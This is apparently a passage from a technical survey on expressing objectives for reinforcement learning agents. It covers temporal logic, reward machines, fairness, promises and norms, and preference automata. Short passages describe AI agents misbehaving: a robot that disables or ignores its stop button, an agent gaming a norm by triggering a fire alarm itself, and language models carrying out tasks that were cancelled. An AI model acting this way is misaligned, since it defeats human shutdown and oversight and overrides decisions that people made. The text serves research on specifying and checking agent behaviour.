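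*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) changes the logic by building the discount factor into the formula, and shows how to compile formulas with a single discount factor into reward machines. The two formalisms then agree, but "infinitely often" loses its exact meaning. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) instead changes the machine by attaching rewards to a Büchi automaton. This keeps the exact meaning and lets a designer require infinitely many visits while rewarding some ways of making them more than others.

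### Weaker, stronger or incomparable

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls reward machines less expressive than LTL, because they cannot express specifications over infinite sequences. Toro Icarte and colleagues, on the other hand, write that reward machines can reward behaviour to varying degrees in ways that earlier approaches, including temporal logic, could not. These claims rest on different assumptions:

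| Claim | Assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machines can express more | Traces are finite | A machine can reward an even number of visits, and no LTLf formula defines it |
| Reward machines miss something that LTL can express | Traces are infinite and the machine has to judge them by finite beginnings or discounted rewards | G F charger |
| Neither includes the other | Both have to rank policies in environments that run forever | See the next table |

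On finite traces, reward machines can express everything LTLf can, since every LTLf formula converts to a reward machine. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that the same holds for the "safe" and "co-safe" parts of LTL, where a finite prefix is enough to establish a violation (safe) or a success (co-safe). The thesis goes too far when it calls regular expressions "strictly weaker" than LTL on infinite traces. No LTL formula expresses the pharmacist's rule on infinite traces either, but a reward machine can penalize the first prescription that breaks it.

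Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) made the most general comparison in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which covers 17 ways of stating an objective. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. LTL ranks policies by the probability that they satisfy a formula, and reward machines rank them by expected discounted reward. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, since a machine with a single state gives a Markov reward. The other pairs among Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and long-run average reward are all incomparable. These three tasks separate the last three formalisms:

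| Task | LTL | Reward machine | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank "always do A" above "always do B", and that above "always do C" | no | yes | yes |
| Prefer one of two routes that later join and continue in the same way forever | yes | yes | no |
| Give full credit to every policy that is certain to reach a place sooner or later, and none to a policy that never does | yes | no | yes |

LTL fails at the first task because a formula is either true or false of a run, so without randomness one formula can only sort policies into two groups. A ranking with three levels needs several formulas or numerical weights. Average reward fails at the second task because two different steps at the beginning do not change an average over an infinite run.

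For the third task, suppose a robot moves to the charger with probability α at each step and otherwise stays where it is. If α is above zero, the robot is certain to arrive eventually, so F charger has probability 1 whether α is 0.5 or 0.001. If α is zero, the probability drops to 0. The expected discounted reward has no such jump. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, it is about 0.91 for α = 0.5, 0.01 for α = 0.001, and 0 for α = 0. Subramani and colleagues prove that for every reward machine, a very small change in the policy can change the expected discounted reward only by a very small amount. Not everyone would want the jump in probability, since an owner who needs the robot this afternoon has good reason to treat an α of 0.001 as almost as bad as zero.

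Both LTL and reward machines can express the task of taking a different action in each of two states, which no Markov reward can express. Subramani and colleagues write this task in LTL as (*a*₁ → X *a*₂) and (*a*₂ → X *a*₁).

Subramani and colleagues compare only policies without memory, which choose actions from the current state alone. This is an odd restriction for history-dependent tasks, where a good agent usually also needs to know the reward machine's state. They show that every "cannot express" result still holds when policies may use the past, but some of the positive results fail. For example, if policies have no memory, one can reproduce any reward machine's ranking from how often each policy makes each transition, with later transitions counting for less. Two policies with memory can have the same weighted frequencies but make the transitions in a different order, and a reward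 machine can give them different rewards.

### Fairness and counting

Automata and formulas share a limit that matters for fairness, because neither can keep a count that may grow forever. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, give the example of 80,000 doses of vaccine for two countries, A and B. Under one plan, A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and B receives the same in each of the next two. Under the other plan, both countries receive 10,000 every month. Both plans end in equality, but A's lead along the way is very different:

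| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Both every month | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four kinds of fairness by when somebody checks the balance:

- **Long-term fairness** depends only on the balance at the end, so both plans are equally fair.
- **Periodic fairness** depends on the balance after every *p* steps. A check every two months finds A's lead of 40,000.
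- **Anytime fairness** depends on the balance at every step.
- **Bounded fairness** depends on the balance at moments that events determine, such as after each million doses.

A "status function" maps every possible history to a number for each person or country, such as the doses they have received so far. Another function combines these numbers into a fairness score. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track a status function exactly when the function is "value-regular", meaning that it takes only finitely many values and the histories that produce each value form a regular language.

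An unlimited count is not value-regular. Suppose a memory has 1,000 states and a robot hands out doughnuts to Alice and Bob. There are 1,001 histories in which Alice has received between 0 and 1,000 doughnuts and Bob none, so at least two of them must lead to the same memory state, say those in which Alice has 300 and 700. If Bob now receives 300 doughnuts, he and Alice are equal in one history and Alice is 400 ahead in the other, but the memory state is the same in both.

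If the number of doughnuts has a fixed limit, a finite automaton can in principle keep count of them. With 24 doughnuts and three children, there are 2,925 possible combinations of counts, which a computer can store easily. A stricter rule can also need less memory than a lenient one. If Alice and Bob must never be more than one doughnut apart, an automaton with four states is enough: "equal", "Alice ahead", "Bob ahead" and "rule broken". If they only have to be equal at the end, after any number of doughnuts, the rule needs unlimited memory. Periodic fairness also needs a counter that restarts every *p* steps, a kind of cycle that an automaton can express but LTLf cannot.

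Alamdari and colleagues compared agents with different kinds of memory in a simulated doughnut shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Five customers come to the counter at random, and a doughnut goes to waste if the server gives it to someone who is not there. Their method, FairQCM, stores how many doughnuts each customer has received. After each real step, it computes what would have followed if the stored counts had been different, and learns from these imagined cases as well as the real one. Its results were fairer than those of agents that stored the same counts but did not use imagined cases, and fairer than those of an agent with a recurrent network. FairQCM also did best in a simulated bank that had to balance loans between two groups while making a profit of at least 10 per cent.

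An episode of 100 steps keeps the counts small. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, studied what happens when they grow. They propose that the memory should fade. If *uₜ* is what a person receives at step *t*, the memory becomes

*Zₜ* = γₚ *Zₜ₋₁* + *uₜ*,

where γₚ is a discount factor for the past. If γₚ is 1, nothing fades and *Z* can grow without limit. If γₚ is below 1, *Z* never exceeds *u*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γₚ), where *u*ₘₐₓ is the most anyone can receive in one step. With γₚ at 0.9 and *u*ₘₐₓ at 1, the limit is 10, and the weight of an old event halves about every 6.6 steps.

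In one example, Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob joins. Suppose she receives one item at each step. Under perfect recall, Bob then receives every item for ten steps to catch up, which may seem unfair to Alice, since he was not there to be passed over. With γₚ at 0.9, their remembered totals are equal after about five steps.

Kumar and Yeoh trained agents to distribute two items per step among ten people, two of whom nearly always had a high need. Episodes lasted 100 to 10,000 steps. Agents with perfect recall did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than agents without memory. Agents with fading memory kept inequality low even in the longest episodes. How quickly the memory should fade depended on the measure of fairness. A γₚ of 0.9 was enough when the agent maximised the product of everyone's totals, but the agent needed 0.99 when only the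 worst-off person counted.

Fading memory is a substitute for equal treatment over an unlimited period, but it means something different. If γₚ is 0.9 and each step is a month, a shortage five years ago has about 0.2 per cent of its original weight. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research finding that people discount distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. This research describes how people tend to judge, but a country that went without vaccines may not accept it as a reason to discount the shortage.

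The memory is also bounded, but it can still be large. To fit it into an automaton, a designer has to round *Z*. Rounding to steps of 0.1 gives about 100 levels per person in this example, and 100¹⁰ combinations for ten people. The designer could instead store only how far each person is ahead of the worst-off, as Alamdari and colleagues did in some of their experiments. These differences stay small as long as the agent is fair, and older events still count as much as recent ones. Kumar and Yeoh did not include this kind of memory in their comparison.

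### Alternatives, risk and comparisons between runs

Even unlimited memory would not help specify preferences about things that did not happen. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can follow without ever returning. They call such tasks modal, because they concern what is possible, and note that LTL formulas only describe what actually occurs.

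"It must always remain possible to stop the robot" is a modal preference because it concerns what could happen. If nobody tries to stop it, a robot with a working stop button produces the same trace as one whose button wire has been cut, so LTL cannot distinguish them. Adding a proposition for cut wires would catch this case, but it would miss a robot that locks the door to the room where the button is.

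Branching-time logics can state the preference directly. Computation tree logic (CTL) treats the future as a tree of possible paths and adds two symbols to the temporal operators, A for "on every path" and E for "on at least one path". A larger logic, CTL*, includes both CTL and LTL. The CTL formula A G E F stopped means that wherever the robot ends up, some continuation leads to a stop. This is weaker than most people would want, because that continuation may depend on the robot's cooperation. A robot that could stop but would ignore the button satisfies the formula.

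Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as the task does. For the stop button, a designer can work out which states allow a stop, label them with the proposition "stoppable", and write G stoppable. But if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward works in all environments. The designer has to know how the environment works and repeat the analysis whenever it changes. Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents learn in environments that nobody has modelled.

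Skalse and Abate also study attitudes to risk. Many people would prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often describe such people as maximising the expected value of a function of the reward that flattens out, such as the square root. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, the return from one is the return from the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. No Markov reward can therefore turn returns into their square roots.

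Memory solves part of this problem. If only finitely many totals are possible, a reward machine can store the total and give its square root as the reward at the end. The certain option then has an expected reward of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But some attitudes to risk concern a policy's chances across many runs. A hospital may want deliveries to succeed with a probability of at least 99 per cent and not care about improvement beyond that. Subramani and colleagues show that scoring individual runs cannot express such a threshold, because if success scores higher than failure, a higher probability of success is always better. Probabilistic temporal logics can express it by attaching the threshold to the formula.

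A similar difference arises when people's interests conflict. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace several rewards only if the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Suppose a robot can give Alice 10 items and Bob none, give Bob 10 and Alice none, or give each 4. Someone who cares most about the worse-off person prefers the equal split. But with positive weights, one of the unequal options always has a higher weighted sum than the equal split.

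Suppose the robot can also toss a coin and give all 10 items to the winner. Each person then gets 5 items in expectation, so if "worse-off" refers to expected amounts, the coin toss is better than the equal split. If it refers to what people actually receive in each run, the coin toss is worse, because one person always gets nothing. A reward machine with enough memory can express the preference about what people receive, but not the one about expected amounts.

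Other preferences compare one run with another. Suppose a bank wants two applicants with the same finances to receive the same decision, whatever their names are. Granting both loans may be fine, and so may refusing both, but granting one and refusing the other is wrong. An LTL formula cannot express this preference because it applies to each run separately, so if it accepts a run with a grant and a run with a refusal, it also accepts the two together.

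Conditions on a whole set of runs are called hyperproperties. HyperLTL extends LTL to such conditions by naming the runs that a formula compares. The bank's rule becomes "for all runs π and π′, if the finances are the same in π and π′, then the bank grants the loan in π if and only if it grants it in π′". To detect a violation, someone has to compare applications, for example by submitting the same finances under two different names, because even a more detailed record of a single application would not reveal it.

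## Can temporal logic express promises, duties and making amends?

A robot may have a duty to bring Alice her mail today because it promised her yesterday that it would. Temporal logic describes this kind of dependence, in which an earlier event makes later behaviour right or wrong. But a promise also involves two parties, one of whom can cancel it.

### The life of a promise

Researchers who study systems of several agents call such a promise a social commitment. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, define it by four elements. The debtor makes the promise to the creditor. The antecedent is the condition that triggers the debt, and the consequent is the content, which the debtor has to bring about. If a robot promises Alice to bring her mail once it arrives, the robot is the debtor, Alice the creditor, the arrival the condition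 and the delivery the content. These are the main states of the commitment:

| State | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|
| Conditional | The robot has promised, but the mail has not arrived |
| Detached | The mail has arrived, so the robot now owes Alice the delivery |
| Satisfied | Alice has her mail |
| Violated | The mail arrived, but the robot can no longer deliver it as promised, or has called the promise off |
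| Expired | The mail can no longer arrive |
| Terminated | Alice has released the robot, or the robot called the promise off before the mail arrived |

Only Alice can release the robot. The robot can cancel, but once the mail has arrived, cancelling is a violation.

*Tosca* (2017) uses the language Cupid, which attaches deadlines to both the condition and the content of a commitment. In its example, a merchant who quotes a price commits to ship within 5 time units of the payment, provided the customer pays within 10 units of the quote. If the customer pays at time 7, the merchant has to ship by time 12. If the customer never pays, the commitment expires and nobody has done wrong. A single LTL formula can separate broken promises from all others, but telling kept, released and expired promises apart as well requires several formulas, or an automaton with a different final state for each outcome.

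Someone also has to decide whether the debtor has done what it promised. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes nine statuses for commitments between agents that delegate work to each other. A task counts as discharged only after the delegator has verified the evidence that it was done. Insufficient evidence is not by itself a violation, because the debtor may still have work to do.

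### Adding a deadline and a release

The simplest LTL version of a promise is G(promise → F deliver), which has the same form as Pnueli's formula about requests. On an infinite trace, no finite beginning can violate it, because however long Alice has waited, the robot could still deliver at the next step. On a finite trace, the robot must deliver by the end of the trace, whenever that is.

A deadline needs a proposition that becomes true when the time is up. The formula is then

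G(promise → ((not deadline) U deliver)),

and it is violated as soon as the deadline arrives without a delivery. To let Alice release the robot, one adds a second way to end the wait:

G(promise → ((not deadline) U (deliver or release))).

The table evaluates the three formulas on finite traces that all begin with {promise}.

| Rest of the trace | "Eventually" only | With deadline | With deadline and release |
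|---|---|---|---|
| {deliver}, {deadline} | true | true | true |
| {deadline}, {deliver} | true | false | false |
| {release}, {deadline} | false | false | true |
| {deadline}, {release} | false | false | false |
| { }, { } | false | false | false |

In the fourth trace, Alice lets the robot off after the deadline. She can forgive the broken promise, but she can no longer release the robot from it. The formula is false on the last trace, even though that trace ends before the deadline and the promise is still open. Allowing G(not deadline) as an alternative after the arrow fixes this, as it did for the desk owner's rule.

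The condition is harder to add. G(promise → G(arrive → ((not deadline) U (deliver or release)))) would oblige the robot to bring all later mail as well, and would ignore a release that Alice gave before the mail came. If *D* stands for (not deadline) U (deliver or release), a promise about the next arrival only is

G(promise → (((not arrive) U (release or (arrive and *D*))) or G(not arrive))).

A promise can be about the order of events. Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio (2011), in *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations*, discuss the rule that a physician's referral should precede a surgeon's procedure. If the surgeon operates first, an LTL formula for this order is false, but the formula does not show whether the physician was too late or the surgeon too early. They therefore put the order inside a commitment, as in C(*x*, *y*, true, *a* before *b*). The debtor *x* is then liable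 to *y* unless both events happen in this order.

### Who may release a promise

All these formulas assume a detector that recognizes a valid release. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as assistants in a scripted workplace chat. A team member asks the assistant to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. In most episodes, someone then tries to call it off. Under their rule, only the creditor, someone the creditor has named, or someone authorized by the operator's policy can release the promise, so outranking the creditor is not enough.

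When the instructions contained no policy on releases, the models made opposite errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, carried out the task in 69 per cent of the runs where the creditor had directly cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the task in 89 per cent of the runs where a colleague without authority told it to. Some of those drops were due to forgetting, since it also dropped 31 per cent of the promises that nobody had cancelled.

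Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep a ledger of their promises, listing whom each promise was owed to and its current status. They also tried a one-paragraph policy on who may release a model from a promise.

| Model | Carried out a released promise, no ledger | Same, with ledger | Fully correct, policy only | Fully correct, policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 44% | 48% |
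| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 63% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 4% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 24% | 35% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 0% | 49% | 83% |

The ledger serves as an automaton's state. The policy does part of the job of the labelling function, which has to decide whether "don't bother" counts as a release. Without the policy, the models recorded between 42 and 85 per cent of invalid cancellations as releases, and then dropped more promises than before. The ledger therefore made this error worse when the models had no correct rule for reading events. In the last two columns, only gpt-6-luna's gain is clearly larger than chance variation.

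### Duties that begin with a violation

A broken promise usually creates a new duty, for example to apologize or to pay for the damage. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies when somebody violates another obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to place an order next. The new duty can also fall on somebody other than the violator. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites Article 36, under which an authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation if that body no longer meets the requirements.

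The obvious LTL version of the cabinet example is G full and G((not full) → X order), but its second half has no effect. If the cabinet is always full, the second half is automatically true. If the cabinet is ever not full, the whole formula is false whether or not the agent places an order, so the agent gains nothing by making amends.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, used a more complicated case to argue that LTL may be unsuitable for norms. His privacy act is fictional, but he modelled it on Australian law:

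- **Section 1.** Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- **Section 2.** Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
- **Section 3.** Nobody may collect medical information unless they may collect personal information.

Suppose an organization without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes amends for collecting it. But the organization was never allowed to collect personal information, so it was not allowed to collect medical information either, and nothing excuses that second violation. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

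His translation treats a prohibition as "always not" and a permission as the absence of a prohibition. Since not G(not personal) is the same as F personal, "may collect" becomes "will eventually collect". With standard operators in place of one that he defined for amends, his four formulas are:

1. (not order) → (G(not personal) or F(personal and F destroy))
2. order → F personal
3. G(not personal) → G(not medical)
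4. F personal → F medical

The organization's trace is { }, {personal, medical}, {destroy}, followed by empty labels. At the start, formula 1 is true because the destruction follows the collection, and formula 2 is true because there is no court order. Formula 3 is true because the organization collects personal information, which makes the formula's "if" part false. Formula 4 is true because the organization also collects medical information. All four formulas remain true at every later step, so the translation accepts a run that breaks the law.

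Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. To be allowed to do something is not the same as being about to do it. Under formula 2, an organization that obtained a court order and decided not to use it would be breaking the rules. Instead of translating each section, they describe three classes of runs:

| Class | Formula | Governatori's run |
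|---|---|---|
| Compliant | G(order or (not personal and not medical)) | false |
| Weakly compliant | F(not order and personal) and G((not order and personal) → F destroy) and G((not order) → not medical) | false, because of the last part |
| Violating | F(not order and (medical or (personal and not F destroy))) | true |

Their formulas therefore match the lawyers' verdict. They also put every run into exactly one class. A run is violating if someone collects medical information without an order, or if someone collects personal information without an order and no destruction follows. Any other run is weakly compliant if it contains a collection of personal information without an order, and compliant if it doesn't.

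The formulas are still more lenient than the act. If an organization illegally collects three files on three days and destroys one of them on the fourth, "destroy" is true after each collection, so the run counts as weakly compliant. The formulas also set no deadline for destruction, so on an endless trace there is no moment at which failing to destroy a file becomes a violation. Alechina and colleagues mention that a real law would set a time limit, and that (not read) U destroyed would better express that a file must be destroyed before it is accessed.

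### What the reply leaves open

Alechina and colleagues have shown that LTL can describe which runs break these rules, but a person first had to work out which runs those were. Section 3 of the act refers to whether the organization may collect personal information, without mentioning court orders, so a reader has to consult Section 1 to find out when collection is allowed. If parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent, the rule on medical information would change too, without any amendment to Section 3. In the LTL version, somebody would have to replace "order" in all three formulas.

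Governatori had anticipated much of this reply. He conceded that his example defeats only one translation, and that one could always list the legal runs and build formulas from them. But he objected that humans would then have done all the legal reasoning beforehand. He also pointed out that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic, the classic logic of obligation and permission. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. LTL can state a legal system's verdicts on runs, but it does not derive those verdicts from rules and exceptions, or update them when a rule changes.

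### A separate reasoner for norms

One alternative leaves the legal reasoning to a separate program, such as the "normative supervisor" that Neufeld, Governatori and two others introduced in 2021. It uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. For example, a rule against proceeding at a red light would also forbid turning right, which counts as proceeding, but an exception permits the turn if it is safe. At every step, the supervisor uses a theorem prover to work out which actions the rules forbid in the current state. It can then block those actions or, during training, penalize the agent for taking them.

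*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) compared both uses in a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The player earns 200 extra points for eating the ghost while it is blue. Under the rules, Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

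| Penalties in training | Blocking in play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Blocking alone enforced the rule but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy it could no longer carry out. Neufeld compares this to a car that isn't told it may not cross private land until it reaches the gate, and then has to turn back. With penalties in training, the agent could take the rule into account when planning.

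She then added a permission to eat the blue ghost. The theorem prover derived that the prohibition no longer applied, and the trained agent went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game. She did not have to rewrite the other rules, which is the advantage of this approach over a list of LTL formulas. In a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, where the permission covered only the blue one, the agent at first avoided both because its simplified description of the game did not include the ghosts' colours. It could not learn the distinction until Neufeld added them.

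The penalties did not capture duties to make amends. Suppose an agent must choose one of three actions, *a*, *b* or *c*, and ought to take *a* or, failing that, *b*. Since it can take only one, the duty to take *a* forbids both *b* and *c*. Both therefore bring the same penalty, even though the agent should prefer *b*. The supervisor also evaluates an action using only the current state, so a rule about an earlier promise works only if that state includes a record of the promise.

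Translating the rules into LTL automatically may only partly combine the two approaches. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm for this and tests it in a game about a merchant who collects resources. The algorithm can handle priorities between norms but has difficulty with contrary-to-duty obligations.

### Penalties for each violation

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, instead write a separate LTLf formula for each way of breaking a norm, and attach a penalty to each formula. They penalize violations rather than reward compliance because an agent also complies with a rule that does not currently apply, and could prolong its run just to collect the rewards. The violation of a promise with a deadline is

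F(promise and ((not deliver) U deadline)).

This formula is false if the run ends before the deadline, so a promise that is still open does not count as broken. A delivery at the same step as the deadline counts as late.

Separate penalties also give an agent a reason to make amends. If the penalty is 10 for failing to keep the medicine cabinet full and another 5 for failing to order supplies afterwards, an agent that keeps it full incurs no penalty, one that fails but places the order incurs 10, and one that does neither incurs 15. These totals reproduce the ranking of compliant, weakly compliant and violating runs.

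Someone still has to choose the penalties. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective and gives an algorithm that computes the penalties from an order of priority. A designer can switch off a learned norm without retraining the agent by setting the norm's weight to zero. The paper also proves that if a policy is optimal for every norm at once, it minimizes the discounted number of violations of each. With γ at 0.9, a violation ten steps later counts only about a third as much, so the guarantee favours late violations over early ones.

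Strict priorities can also stop an agent from acting. In the larger maze of the 2022 experiments, an agent that put the norm above everything else stayed where it was, because moving always risked a violation. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) therefore lets a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a slight loss on a more important one. It reports better overall performance in Pac-Man with agents that use neural networks.

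*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) returns to the separate reasoner but gives it several advisers, each representing a party such as the user, the manufacturer or the law. The advisers exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can defeat that argument, restoring the norm. An algorithm extracts such arguments from examples of past decisions, so nobody has to write them all by hand. Alcaraz tested the agents in simulated taxi tasks.

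He also describes what he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms much as other agents game their rewards. For instance, a robot that may enter a locked room only during a fire alarm could set off the alarm itself. A reasoner that looks only at the current state would conclude that the exception applies. A temporal specification could distinguish this run from one with a real fire if it included a proposition for who set off the alarm.

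### Several promises at once

Suppose the robot promises Alice one parcel and Bob another. If the labels do not distinguish the parcels, the trace {promise}, {promise}, {deliver} satisfies G(promise → F deliver) even though the robot delivered only one parcel, because that delivery comes after both promises. The commitments in *Tosca* avoid this problem by giving each quote an identifier that the payment must match. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) describes similar links in a purchase, where the offer must concern the item the buyer requested and the payment must equal the price in the offer.

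For a few known parcels, a designer can copy the propositions and write one formula for each parcel, but the combined automaton grows quickly as parcels are added. If each of ten parcels can be "not promised", "promised" or "broken promise", there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations before the automaton tracks any dates. If new parcels keep arriving, no fixed list of formulas can cover them all.

First-order temporal logic replaces the copies with variables: for every parcel *x*, G(promise(*x*) → F deliver(*x*)). *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) applies a logic of this family, LTLfMT, to rewards. LTLfMT replaces simple propositions with conditions on numbers, names and database entries. For example, one condition for a warehouse robot is that it is within distance *r* of an object with identifier H123 and weight below 10. A general-purpose solver checks the condition,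 so nobody has to program a separate detector for every task.

However, their grammar allows "for every *x*" only within a condition about a single step, so the formula about parcels lies outside it. A designer can get around this by keeping the open promises in a ledger that is part of the state, and requiring

G(for every *x*, if *x* is open, then today ≤ due(*x*)).

The automaton for this formula only has to track whether the robot has missed a date, because the ledger stores the rest. However, the ledger can grow without limit. Olivieri and colleagues warn that quantifiers such as "for every" can also mean that no program can decide all questions about a formula, and they identify a smaller fragment that translates easily into automata. They tested this fragment on continuous control tasks with arithmetic conditions, not on promises.

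An agent with several open promises also has to decide which to keep first. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) represents a duty by a trigger, a required result and a time limit. For example, when a river is more than 30 per cent polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The paper's agents fulfil duties in the order they arose, so they can break promises they could have kept. If one duty takes 15 steps and is due in 30, and just afterwards another arises that takes 10 steps and is due in 20, the agent finishes the second about five steps late. Doing the second first would meet both deadlines.

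## Can degrees of preference be expressed and learned from comparisons?

An LTL formula only accepts or rejects a trace, but people make finer distinctions. They rank outcomes, accept a little less of one thing for more of another, and sometimes cannot say which of two outcomes is better. Numerical penalties, like those for the empty medicine cabinet, produce a ranking but cannot leave two outcomes unranked, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Several recent methods put the ranking into the specification itself and learn it from comparisons between runs.

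### Ranks in place of acceptance

Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, represent preferences with an automaton whose states have partially ordered ranks instead of being accepting or rejecting. To compare two traces, one runs both through the automaton and compares the ranks of their final states. Traces with the same rank are equally good, and a trace with a higher rank is better. If the partial order places neither rank above the other, the traces are incomparable.

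In their example, a bee robot pollinates a garden of tulips, daisies and orchids. It has a limited battery, cannot work in the rain and must stay put whenever it meets a bird, so it may not get to every flower. Its supervisor distinguishes four temporal goals, each a set of traces that count as the same kind of outcome:

- *p*₁: tulips first, then at least one other type
- *p*₂: two types, starting with daisies or orchids
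- *p*₃: only tulips
- *p*₄: nothing at all, or only daisies, or only orchids

The supervisor likes *p*₁ best and *p*₄ least, and does not rank *p*₂ against *p*₃. If a third type of flower changes nothing, six states are enough to track these goals:

| State | Goal | After tulips | After daisies | After orchids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | *p*₄ | only tulips | only daisies | only orchids |
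| Only tulips | *p*₃ | no change | tulips first | tulips first |
| Only daisies | *p*₄ | other first | no change | other first |
| Only orchids | *p*₄ | other first | other first | no change |
| Tulips first | *p*₁ | no change | no change | no change |
| Other first | *p*₂ | no change | no change | no change |

The run "tulips, daisies" ends in "tulips first", so it achieves *p*₁. The run "daisies, tulips" covers the same flowers but ends in "other first" and achieves only *p*₂, so the supervisor prefers the first run. If the rain starts early and the robot pollinates only tulips, the run achieves *p*₃. That run is worse than "tulips, daisies", better than "orchids" alone, and incomparable with "daisies, tulips".

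Incomparable outcomes differ from equally good ones in how a small improvement affects the choice between them. If two outcomes are equally good, making one slightly better settles the choice. However, a supervisor who cannot weigh a second type of flower against an early start on the tulips will probably still be unable to choose if one option also lets the robot finish a minute sooner.

The ranks do not show how much better one goal is than another. Suppose one flight plan is certain to achieve *p*₂, while another has an even chance of *p*₁ or *p*₄, depending on the weather. The order of the four goals does not settle which plan the supervisor should choose. In earlier work, Rahmani and Fu developed planning algorithms for uncertain environments that compute most-preferred policies, which may be incomparable with one another.

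### Learning the ranks

Now suppose the supervisor has never written down the four goals and only compares pairs of runs, answering "this one is better", "equally good" or "I can't compare them". A program has to work out both the goals and their order from these answers.

Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any preference automaton with at most *k* states fits a given set of comparisons. Checking a proposed automaton is easy, because a program only has to run every compared pair through it. Finding one is as hard as the older problem of finding a small automaton that accepts a list of good traces and rejects a list of bad ones. One can restate the older problem as comparisons by calling all good traces equally good, all bad traces equally bad, and every good trace better than every bad one, so a fast method for fitting preference automata would solve the older problem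 too.

Their algorithm is fast, but finds the right automaton only if the comparisons are informative enough. It has three stages:

1. **Form the ranks.** The program puts two traces in the same group if a chain of "equally good" answers connects them. Each group becomes a rank, and the "better" answers put the ranks in order.
2. **Build a tree.** The tree has one state for every trace in the sample and for every beginning of such a trace. States for compared traces carry their group's rank, and the others are blank.
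3. **Merge states.** Starting with the shortest traces, the program tries to merge each state with an earlier one. If the same event then leads from the merged state to two different states, it merges those as well. If this would combine two different ranks, it undoes the whole attempt.

For example, the program might try to merge the state after "daisies" with the initial state. Pollinating orchids would then lead from the merged state both to the state for "orchids", with rank *p*₄, and to the state for "daisies, orchids", with rank *p*₂. Because these ranks differ, the program rejects the merger. Merging "daisies, daisies" with "daisies" causes no such conflict.

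The algorithm provably returns the smallest correct automaton if the sample is "characteristic". A sample is characteristic if its traces cover every state and transition of the true automaton, and if, for any two states that differ, some pair of traces reveals the difference. The answers must also determine how any two traces in the sample compare, either directly or through other traces. Without this last condition, the algorithm could treat a pair that nobody asked about as one that the supervisor could not rank, because it marks two ranks as incomparable whenever no chain of "better" answers connects them.

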